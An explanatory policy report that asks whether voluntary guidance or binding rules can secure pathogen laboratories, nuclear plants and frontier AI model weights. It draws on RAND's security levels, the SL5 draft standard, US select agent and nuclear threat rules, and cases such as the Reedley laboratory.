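# Whether non-binding guidance can secure high-risk research facilities and AI model weights

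## What is being protected and what makes a rule binding

High-risk research facilities are laboratories, industrial sites and data centres that hold something that could cause serious harm if it escapes or is stolen. For most of the last century that meant dangerous pathogens, toxic chemicals and radioactive sources. It now also means the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which exist as files on the computers of a few companies. Governments have two broad ways to protect these sites. Non-binding guidance is published advice that an organisation can ignore without penalty. A binding rule is a requirement backed by a penalty, which may come from a statute, a licence, a contract or a condition of funding. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to revise than law, and much of modern laboratory safety began as guidance, so it is reasonable to ask whether guidance alone could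 secure the most dangerous sites.

### What the sites hold and how protection fails

Laboratories that handle pathogens grade their containment by biosafety level (BSL). GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, summarises the four levels. At BSL-1, staff in lab coats and gloves work at a bench with well-characterised agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 is for moderate-risk agents, and staff use a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure, for any procedure that might splash or create an aerosol. BSL-3 is for agents that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease, and all work takes place in the cabinet. BSL-4 is for agents with a high risk of airborne spread and no vaccine or treatment. The laboratory is airtight, its exhaust air is filtered, and researchers may have to wear full-body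 suits. Nineteen countries and Taiwan have BSL-4 laboratories, and four more countries are planning or building them. These levels deal chiefly with containment, which does much more to prevent a pathogen's escape than its theft by staff.

Chemicals and radioactive sources do not reproduce, so a thief has only the quantity taken, and a careful count will in principle reveal the loss. A few bacterial cells can grow into a new stock, so counting vials is a weaker safeguard. Some equipment also needs protection, such as the benchtop synthesiser, which prints DNA inside a laboratory, where the controls on commercial DNA suppliers do not apply.

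AI weights are even harder to keep track of. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until a model performs well, and they hold all of its abilities. Anyone with a copy and enough compute (the chips and data centres on which models run) can use the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to remove any refusals the developer built in. Because a thief takes only a copy, nothing goes missing. Police may recover a stolen radioactive source, but nobody can establish that every copy of a stolen file is gone. The developer can close a customer's account but cannot shut off a copy running on someone else's server. Compute is the only bulky thing the thief still needs, so data centres matter both as the place where the weights are stored and as the means of using them at scale.

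Protection can fail by accident, by outside attack or through an insider. Accidents include an episode in which smallpox vials turned up outside high-containment laboratories (David Gillum and colleagues, *Charting a New Course for Biosafety in a Changing World*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). An engineer could also expose model weights by accidentally setting the wrong permissions on a storage server. Outside attackers may break in, hack in or order what they want from a supplier. In the 1990s Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a biological repository. Attackers range from amateurs to the intelligence services of major states, and RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of weights against them on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Insiders have legitimate access, so locks and passwords do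 not stop them from stealing, leaking or sabotaging.

In laboratories, biosafety deals with accidents, while biosecurity deals with theft and deliberate misuse. Biosafety grew out of microbiology and worker protection, and biosecurity out of national defence and law enforcement. According to Issues in Science and Technology, few practitioners know both fields deeply. A laboratory can therefore follow excellent safety advice and still be vulnerable to theft.

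### From advice to licence

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are the two ends of a range, and most real arrangements lie somewhere between them.

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is a well-known example of pure advice. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the manual jointly with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research. The manual first appeared in 1984 and defines the US biosafety levels. Its foreword calls it "an advisory document" and says it is not intended as regulation, but acknowledges that some may use it that way. A laboratory does not break the law merely by disregarding BMBL.

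Guidance can become binding when a funder makes compliance a condition of its grants. NIH has long made its guidelines on genetically engineered material a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026). The newer and harsher *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is roughly work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, where the result could do significant damage to society. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, and an independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An institution that violates the policy may lose its current funding immediately and its eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until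 mid-January 2027 to write these terms into their awards.

Under the same policy, the government only "strongly encourages" institutions that take no federal money to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for funds. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such research at every US organisation would require a statute.

Funding conditions can still cover work beyond the project that receives the money. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), on which consultation closed in October, proposes requiring institutions with any NIH funding to apply the agency's biosafety policy to all their biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, whoever pays for it. The draft would also add natural human pathogens to the engineered material that the current guidelines cover. NIH can only try to persuade institutions that the policy wouldn't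 bind, and it asked commenters how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

A funding condition can also affect the recipient's suppliers. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027, recipients of federal life-science funds must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders for dangerous sequences. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, points out that suppliers serving both federally funded and private buyers may well screen every order, but that those selling only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. Using research grants to secure AI weights would have the same weakness, since the companies that build the most capable models rely mainly on private capital.

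Private parties can create obligations without any government. Shops that accept payment cards must meet a data security standard, PCI DSS, because their contracts with banks require it. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012), which maintains the standard, does not run compliance programmes or impose consequences, and leaves the card brands to decide on financial or operational sanctions. The threat is severe in principle, since a shop that cannot take cards loses much of its trade. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025), which compares the standard with two European Union laws on cybersecurity and data protection, concludes that enforcement is weak and compliance is low. Sanctions bind only to the extent that someone is willing to apply them, and card brands earn money from the shops they would have to punish.

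A statute backed by inspections removes that conflict of interest. In the United States, anyone who holds a select agent (a pathogen or toxin on a federal list of the most dangerous) must admit federal inspectors, who may come unannounced. The biosafety rule, eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety*, is outcome-based. Containment procedures "must be sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin", but the holder may choose how to achieve this. The holder must also write a biosafety plan and "should consider" BMBL when writing it, so the manual is still legally only advice.

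Inspectors, however, need specific features to check. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection*, the programme builds its checklists from the regulations and from recognised standards, including BMBL. Its *Inspection Checklist for BSL-3 Laboratories* pairs the words "sufficient to contain" with a feature to verify, two consecutive self-closing doors. Another line calls for a hands-free sink. Both features are in BMBL's account of BSL-3, as the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* from ABSA, the biosafety profession's association, confirms. A laboratory with a single door could argue that it contains the agent, but the inspector could still mark the item "No". A recommendation can therefore acquire most of the force of law while still being accurately described as advice.

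A licence goes further than inspection because the activity is unlawful until an authority permits it, and the authority can withdraw the permission. US holders of high-activity radioactive sources need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state regulator. Select agent registration works similarly. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* provides for suspension where a breach presents an imminent danger. It provides for revocation where a holder becomes a threat to safety because it is unwilling or unable to meet the requirements, or where it cannot keep the material secure even in storage. Even a wealthy organisation cannot treat losing the right to operate as a cost of business, the way it can treat a fine.

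### How advice and law mix within one country

The obligations that apply to a US laboratory depend on what it holds, what it does and who funds it. Of the instruments described here, only BMBL offers guidance to a private company that cultures an unmodified pathogen not on the select agent list. A university that uses NIH money to alter the same pathogen's genes must follow the NIH Guidelines. If either acquires Ebola virus, the select agent rules apply regardless of funding. Issues in Science and Technology describes the result as a patchwork, with privately funded and do-it-yourself experiments the most likely to fall outside the rules.

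To find comparable material abroad, GAO's analysts first drew ten "key components" of good practice from BMBL, including risk assessment, staff training, inventory management and a biosecurity programme. They added stricter precautions for high-risk agents and research to nine of these, using the select agent regulations and policies on federally funded research with potential for misuse. The resulting benchmark combined advice, regulations and funding conditions. The analysts then searched the public documents of ten G20 members for equivalent text.

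Canada's documents matched all ten components and the European Union's matched nine. China, India and Mexico each matched seven and partly matched the other three. Japan matched none, because its general laboratory safety documents cover only genetically modified organisms. Japanese officials told GAO that research institutes generally take those documents into account for other agents too, and some Japanese universities publish their own safety manuals. For high-risk agents and research, only Australia, Canada and China had text comparable to most of the US precautions, though GAO acknowledged that some governments may keep such documents secret.

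The members' written provisions were thinnest on matters that bear on theft. Nine of the ten members had at least partly comparable text on risk assessment, biosafety programmes and training. But three members, including the United Kingdom, had nothing comparable on a biosecurity programme, and four had nothing comparable on inventory management.

GAO based these scores on a comparison of texts and did not assess whether any government implements or enforces them. It also did not distinguish requirements from recommendations, so a clause in a criminal statute counted the same as a sentence in a handbook. A high score shows that a government has put the right measures in writing, but not that laboratories have to follow them or do follow them.

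### Why security is hard to measure

For most high-risk assets, a fall in thefts is a nearly useless test of whether a rule works, because successful thefts are rare and many stay hidden. The victim may not know about the theft, especially if the thief copied a file and left the original in place. A victim that does know may have commercial or national security reasons to keep quiet.

A made-up example shows how little a clean record can prove. Suppose that fifty sites each face a 1% chance of theft per year under voluntary guidance, that a binding rule would halve that risk, and that half of all thefts never come to light. Over five years, the expected number of known thefts is 1.25 under guidance and about 0.6 under the rule. The chance of no known thefts is roughly 29% under guidance and 54% under the rule. A clean five-year record is therefore less than twice as likely under the rule,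 even though the rule halves the risk.

Incident counts also mislead because reporting rules differ. Holders of select agents must report a theft, loss or release immediately, and the NIH draft would require institutions to post their incident reports on a public website. Facilities with no such duty can have just as many incidents but far fewer on the public record. Binding rules also tend to apply to the most dangerous sites, where more can go wrong and more people are looking for problems. Comparing regulated with unregulated facilities could therefore make regulation look harmful even when it was working.

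Researchers mostly measure whether an organisation has adopted a safeguard, such as a lock, a background check or an inventory, which is easier than measuring security itself. Adoption matters because a safeguard that nobody has installed protects nothing, but how strongly it indicates security depends on the safeguard and the attacker. For example, two self-closing doors are easy to verify and help contain a laboratory's air, but they will not stop an employee with a key card.

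## Deciding which attackers a site must withstand

Nobody can judge whether a site is secure without first saying who might attack it, because a lock that keeps out a burglar may not delay an intelligence service for a minute. The choice of attacker also determines much of the cost. A fence and a guard are enough to stop vandals, but stopping a trained squad with explosives and a helper on the staff takes something closer to a garrison. Since 1979, US nuclear regulation has formally defined which attackers sites must withstand. Researchers have now described the possible thieves of AI weights in comparable detail, but their descriptions are only advice.

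### The attacker that US nuclear plants must plan for

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2012) defines the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "design basis threat" as the most severe attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel. It covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. One version, for sabotage, applies to power reactors and the most sensitive fuel plants. Another, for theft of bomb-usable material, applies only to those fuel plants.

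The Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself defines the threat that nuclear plants must withstand, drawing on regular reviews with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. According to its *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the Commission tightened the requirements by direct order in April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and turned them into a general regulation in 2007. In between, Congress told it to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, very large explosives and help from several employees, but did not require it to adopt any of them. The 2007 rule requires plants to prepare for attackers who are willing to die, who arrive in several groups at several entry points, and who may have inside help, a vehicle or boat bomb, and the ability to attack computers. The Commission had left aircraft out of its proposal because it thought airports and airlines were better placed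 to stop them.

The number of attackers to plan for was more contentious. In the 1990s, the planned-for threat was three attackers and one "passive" insider, who could supply information but would not join the assault, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Some members of the public wanted the new figure to match the 19 hijackers of September 2001. The Commission disagreed, partly because the government's terrorism report had described the attacks as four separate hijackings. The Commission keeps its chosen number secret.

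The design basis threat describes what, in the Commission's words, "private security forces should reasonably have to defend" against. It was never meant to be the worst attack imaginable, and the police, the armed forces and the intelligence services are responsible for anything beyond it.

Only the general description of the threat is public. Specific weapons and ammunition appear in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which the Commission shows only to people with clearance who need them. Much of the content comes from intelligence, and an attacker could learn from a published list what it takes to overwhelm a plant. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threat is demanding enough. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics want the threat to include larger and more sophisticated groups.

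Operators must then show how they would defeat this attacker. They write security, contingency and training plans, which the Commission reviews and approves, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. They later face mock attacks. The duty to withstand the attacker is binding, but the secret documents that describe the attacker in detail legally count as guidance. The Commission can therefore revise them as quickly as an advisory manual, without a new rulemaking, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the public rule.

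### RAND's five attackers and five levels

The nearest equivalent for AI is *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which is based on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. It sorts attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery to a military takeover of the building. Most of these methods have already worked against real targets, and some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

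The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. RAND used these estimates to build five security levels, one for each category. Each level includes all the safeguards in the levels below it and adds safeguards against the methods that first become feasible for its category of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
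|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
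| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, source-code audits of devices, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 mostly involve applying ordinary good practice without gaps. SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. At SL4, the developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, and staff must accept slower, less convenient work. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

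One of the 38 methods is to exploit an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the specialised software on which developers train and run their models. When RAND announced the study, it put an amateur's chance of success at less than 20% and the most capable states' chance at more than 80%. Each category of attacker has, by definition, all the abilities of the one below, so the chances of professional hackers, crime syndicates and ordinary state operations should lie between those figures and rise with the attacker's resources.

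The right defence changes with the security level. At SL1 and SL2 the developer relies on increasingly frequent updates, which protect only against flaws that someone has already found and fixed. At SL3 the developer must assume that attackers know of unreported flaws, so it minimises the outside code that touches the weights. At SL4 a limit on outgoing data slows a thief who has already taken control of the software. At SL5 the stored weights have no connection to the outside world.

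These percentages are more useful for ranking attackers than for forecasting thefts. They apply to a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences, and RAND counted a method as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even when other steps remained. A well-defended developer should face a lower risk from each attempt, but repeated attempts raise the total risk. If one amateur had a 10% chance, for example, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The estimates are also expert opinion, which RAND rounded to what it called a conceptual centre of the views it heard.

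The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

Deciding which attackers to plan for is difficult partly because the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, so a list drawn from known cases will understate what those states can do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask the intelligence agencies what they have seen, but a company's security team usually has to rely on published cases and whatever officials choose to share.

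### Turning the levels into working standards

RAND's 2024 benchmarks were mostly short descriptions such as "insider threat program", which left engineers a lot to work out. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, provides the detail for one level. It sets out 262 controls against 31 highly feasible methods of attack, and RAND expects a developer to be able to introduce them in stages over six to twelve months. The controls are adapted from SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many organisations already use that catalogue, which should make the framework easier to adopt and audit.

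SL5 is different because money and determination cannot produce it in a year. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) of the SL5 Task Force published a first draft covering only the measures that take longest to prepare. The task force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The standard is meant to withstand an adversary equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, using state infrastructure and access built up over decades. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

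Construction requirements are one reason to start early. The draft borrows from the rules for building rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material, including shielding against the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. The SL5 network would have no connection to outside networks. Within it, the systems that use the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data could leave.

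The limit on outgoing data works because frontier model weights are so large. In 2024, RAND estimated their size in terabytes and expected them to grow. If an enclave could send out only one megabit per second (an illustrative figure), stealing one terabyte would take about 93 days, which gives defenders time to notice. But the limit also obstructs legitimate work. Larger transfers would require encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites.

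Chips take even longer to change than buildings. The draft calls for AI processors that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer or physically tampers with the hardware, and current commercial chips fall short of this. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, so a developer that wants them has to influence the chip while it is being designed.

Staffing is slow because a company can interview references and monitor its employees but lacks a government's powers to investigate them. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting as the strongest system a private company could manage, and leave open whether that is enough without government involvement.

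The timetable may already be too slow. The draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating its own AI research, and the draft notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own page, says that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after that threshold. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 study, has called for a national effort to close the gap.

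### Ideas are harder to guard than files

All of this protects the model weights, but a rival can also gain a great deal from learning how the model was made. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can substitute for a large number of chips.

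Limiting outgoing data does little to protect ideas, because an employee can give away an important one in conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen. The researchers identified 44 ways for insights to leak, and the people they consulted rated exploiting human weaknesses as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole. The first two of the study's five "insight security levels" are mostly routine good practice. The top two could involve limits on researchers' travel and communications, which it would be hard to persuade people to accept in a field where they change employers and talk at conferences.

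A developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A rule on AI security therefore has to specify the asset as well as the attacker. If it covered only weights, a company could comply fully and still lose the knowledge needed to build a similar model, although the thief would also need the data and compute to train it.

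### Naming the measures or naming the result

Once the attacker is chosen, a rule can either list the measures a site must install (a prescriptive rule) or require the site to defeat that attacker by any means (an outcome-based rule, which nuclear regulators call "performance-based"). Most rules combine the two. US nuclear plants must defend against the design basis threat, which is an outcome-based requirement, but they must also have at least ten armed responders.

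The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would remove many of the specifics from its rules. Each plant would decide how many armed responders it needs, details about barriers and access controls would move into voluntary guidance, and plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. The design basis threat would remain for operating reactors. The Commission expects the changes to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all the savings going to industry. The proposal was still pending in late October. That month the Commission completed a rule on a different subject, its first major reactor rule under the same presidential order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

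There is a good technical case for parts of the proposal. The current rules set a minimum level of lighting so that guards can see intruders, but modern sensors can detect people at longer range and more reliably than a guard can under that light. A prescriptive rule makes the plant pay for the lamps even if it has such sensors. An outcome-based rule also rewards better design. The proposal would exempt a new reactor from most of the physical security requirements for power reactors if it could not release a dangerous amount of radiation even after a successful attack, and did not depend on guards or operators to prevent the release.

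The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the plan a way for owners to cut spending on guards. Edwin Lyman, the advocacy group's director of nuclear power safety, objects in particular to an option that would let plants rely entirely on local police, who have other duties and less training for a terrorist attack. The Commission would have to approve that arrangement in advance. The group also notes that the Commission recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it set up after the September 2001 attacks.

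The loss of that office matters more under an outcome-based rule than under a prescriptive one. Almost anyone can check that a site has ten guards, but it takes expertise to judge whether six guards and better sensors would defeat a trained squad. Existing plants could also make many of the changes before inspectors verify them. The Commission puts a dollar figure on the savings, but for security it offers only its judgement that protection will remain adequate. Without a skilled inspector to test that judgement, whatever the operator has already decided to do tends to be accepted as adequate.

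AI security has the same problem, and the technology changes faster. RAND warned that flexible frameworks can leave organisations with "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires, and that rigid ones can distract a security team from its own weak points. Its benchmarks tend to be prescriptive, though it advised companies to adapt them. A list of 262 controls is a sensible starting point for SL3, where most measures are familiar. At SL5, where some necessary hardware doesn't exist yet, a requirement to withstand a named attacker would stay relevant longer than a fixed list of controls.

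### Who chooses the level

Voluntary guidance has described the attackers well. The SL5 Task Force produced its draft within about a year, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took five and a half years after September 2001 to complete its general rule. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency contributed to the draft, and a regulator would struggle to assemble that expertise on its own.

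The difference in speed between the Commission and RAND is smaller than it looks. The Commission imposed its main changes by order within nineteen months, while RAND took twenty-seven months to turn its outline of SL3 into a full set of controls. The Commission can also update the secret details without a new rulemaking.

Guidance cannot oblige anyone to choose a security level. RAND described its 2024 benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and said they did not imply what security outcomes were required. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise call their framework descriptive. A developer can agree fully with both studies and still choose SL2.

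A developer may have good commercial reasons to choose a lower security level. The higher levels are expensive and slow down research, and the developer bears all of that itself, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. RAND similarly observed that leaving each organisation to define its own security needs is reasonable if only its own finances are at stake, but not if a breach would affect society at large.

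Even the SL5 draft leaves the main decisions with the company. The developer designates which of its models need protection, and its own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facilities. An honest company could make that work, but a company in a close race with its competitors would be judging its own security when a delay would hurt it most.

A binding choice of attacker can still be a poor one. In the 1990s, the law required sites to withstand a three-person team, which looked inadequate after 2001. Industry can lobby a regulator to plan for a weaker enemy, and secrecy makes the result hard to challenge. But the Commission at least had to publish its general description of the attacker, answer 919 public comments and defend its decision. A developer that privately settles on SL2 doesn't have to explain its choice to anyone unless another rule requires it.

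One compromise is to begin with disclosure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first tell the government how they protect their weights, and that requirements become stricter and more formal as models grow more capable. This would give officials time to learn, and it suits SL3, which a developer could reach within a year of being told to. It suits SL5 much less well, because if the government waits for a dangerous model before requiring protection against major states, the developer won't have the buildings or chips to comply.

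## Finding who holds the material and vetting the people with access

Authorities cannot apply a security standard to a site they do not know about. Inspectors need to know where the sites are, and investigators who recover a stolen pathogen need to know which laboratories could have lost it. The United States had no general register of who held its most dangerous pathogens until the early 2000s. It built one in stages, usually after an incident exposed a gap in the previous arrangement.

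### From research guidelines to a register

US oversight of this work began with genetic engineering. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the risks of moving genes between organisms, and NIH issued its first guidelines the next year. Institutions that follow the guidelines set up biosafety committees, which include outside members, to review their experiments. The riskiest proposals also go to NIH.

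Only NIH-supported institutions that work with engineered genetic material have to follow the guidelines, as NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) confirms. Other laboratories may follow them voluntarily, and many companies have. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone doing such research there, including Harvard and MIT. Congress debated national bills at about the same time but passed none.

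Even perfect compliance with the guidelines would not have shown who held dangerous pathogens. The guidelines cover experiments on altered genes, so a freezer of natural plague bacteria falls outside them. The problem became obvious in 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for making false claims to the supplier, and he received probation.

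Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. From April 1997, a laboratory had to register with the CDC before it sent or received a listed agent, and both parties had to document the shipment. This would have made Harris's purchase much harder. But a laboratory that already had anthrax didn't have to tell anyone unless it sent or received some.

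In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories had been sharing for about twenty years, and the FBI had no complete list of the places that held it. Agents had to trace where the strain had gone and then ask those laboratories for samples, eventually collecting more than 1,000. The process was slow and relied on the cooperation of laboratories where the culprit might work.

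The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain "restricted persons", such as convicted felons and fugitives, from possessing select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended the registration requirement from transferring select agents to possessing them, and it remains the basis of the select agent programme.

Anyone who wants to hold a select agent applies to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, depending on the agent. The application lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access, and names a "responsible official" who is accountable for compliance. Each person on the list sends fingerprints and a form to the FBI for a "security risk assessment", as does anyone who owns or controls the business if the applicant is a private company. Inspectors examine the site, and the registration lasts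 for at most three years. The holder must keep an inventory and a record of who enters. Anyone who knowingly keeps a select agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories are exempt from registration because they can't know in advance what a patient's sample will contain. If they identify a select agent, they must report it and then transfer or destroy it within seven days, unless the authorities direct otherwise. This compromise seems sensible, since registering every hospital would overload the programme with sites that hold nothing dangerous on most days.

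Roughly 230 organisations were on the register in the early 2020s. If another anthrax attack happened now, investigators could draw up a list of lawful holders almost immediately. But the register covers only listed agents, and it depends on holders coming forward.

### Holders the authorities missed

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found workers in lab coats. Later searches found nearly 1,000 laboratory mice and thousands of vials, some labelled as HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and other infectious agents. The occupant, Prestige Biotech, was connected with a business that had sold COVID-19 and pregnancy tests. Prestige Biotech had no city licence, and no biosafety regulator knew it was there.

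The federal arrangements for pathogens had not covered the company. It had no NIH funding, so the NIH guidelines did not bind it, and BMBL is only advice. CDC inspectors visited in May 2023 and reported no sign of select agents, which meant the company had not needed to register. That November, a House select committee criticised the CDC for refusing to test any samples, and reported that local officials had seen a freezer labelled "Ebola". The city had by then destroyed the biological material under a court order, so nobody can now establish what was in every vial.

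Federal prosecutors charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, in October 2023 with selling misbranded test kits and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. As with Harris almost thirty years earlier, they relied on offences that had little to do with holding pathogens. In early 2026, more than two years after the Reedley laboratory became public knowledge, the FBI and local police searched a Las Vegas house they linked to Zhu and took samples from what they suspected was another unlicensed laboratory.

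A longer list of select agents would be a clumsy way to find such places. Ordinary hospitals and universities routinely work with dangerous pathogens such as HIV and tuberculosis, and applying the full select agent rules to all those laboratories would be very expensive. Canada uses graded obligations instead. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, in full force since 2015, a laboratory generally needs a licence to work with or store human pathogens of moderate risk or above, whoever pays for the work. The Act reserves security clearances for the most sensitive agents. Keeping the agents named on the Reedley labels without a licence would probably have been an offence under that law. The authorities would still have had to find the warehouse, but would then have had clear grounds to act.

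A chance discovery by a city employee is poor evidence of how many similar laboratories exist. There could be dozens, or there could be few beyond those in Reedley and Las Vegas. No federal body had the job of finding out. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported in 2014 that GAO had found nobody responsible for planning and overseeing high-containment laboratories as a whole. Their number had grown since the 1990s as agencies pursued their own missions and budgets, and GAO called the resulting oversight fragmented and self-policing.

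A legal duty to report is not enough if nobody checks who has failed to report. The West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, stored ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode. Federal chemical security rules required any site with at least one US ton of it to file a report. The company never filed one, and the Department of Homeland Security, which administered the rules, did not know the plant existed. On 17 April 2013 a fire there set off an explosion that killed 15 people and injured more than 260.

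The government already had the information it needed to find the plant. The company had told the Texas health department that it held up to 270 tons, and it had filed a plan with the Environmental Protection Agency for another chemical, ammonia. Homeland Security only had to compare its list with those agencies' records, which it started doing after the explosion. Registration might not have prevented the disaster, because the programme dealt with theft and sabotage rather than fire safety, and investigators disagreed about the cause. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded in 2016 that someone had set the fire deliberately, while the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, did not determine a cause.

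Equipment sales can also help find unregistered laboratories, provided that sellers record who the buyers are. US agencies have been careless about who buys their equipment. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* describes a GAO investigation of the health and agriculture departments, which sold 1,316 items of surplus equipment between 2022 and 2025. Nine were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers subject to export controls, and the departments had not told the agency handling the disposals about the controls. GAO's investigators used false identities, including that of a non-profit organisation, to obtain four items that experts said could pose a biosecurity risk. The departments had concentrated on decontaminating the equipment and had not assessed who might want it.

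### Whom the NIH draft would reach

NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would close part of the gap. It would cover engineered material, natural human pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can transmit disease) wherever the research may endanger human health. NIH says it also wants to remove red tape for low-risk work. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, and would apply to both existing and new awards.

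A university with a single NIH grant would have to apply the policy even to a privately funded project on unmodified tuberculosis, but a company with no NIH money could run the same project without following the policy. Lack of NIH money alone would have put Prestige Biotech outside the policy.

The word "research" excludes other holders, such as a hospital laboratory that grows bacteria to diagnose a patient or a factory that uses viruses to make test kits. An institution that only stores old samples might argue that it isn't doing research either. Pathogens that infect only animals or crops also seem to fall outside the draft in their natural form, although the select agent rules cover some of the worst. The policy regulates how institutions review projects, so it would not give the government a general register of pathogen holders, even among the institutions it binds.

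The condition on funding may also lead some companies to give up NIH money. A biotechnology firm with one small NIH grant would have to apply the policy to all its biohazard research, and it might decide that the grant was not worth the trouble. It would then have no obligations under the policy. Large universities depend too heavily on NIH to make that choice.

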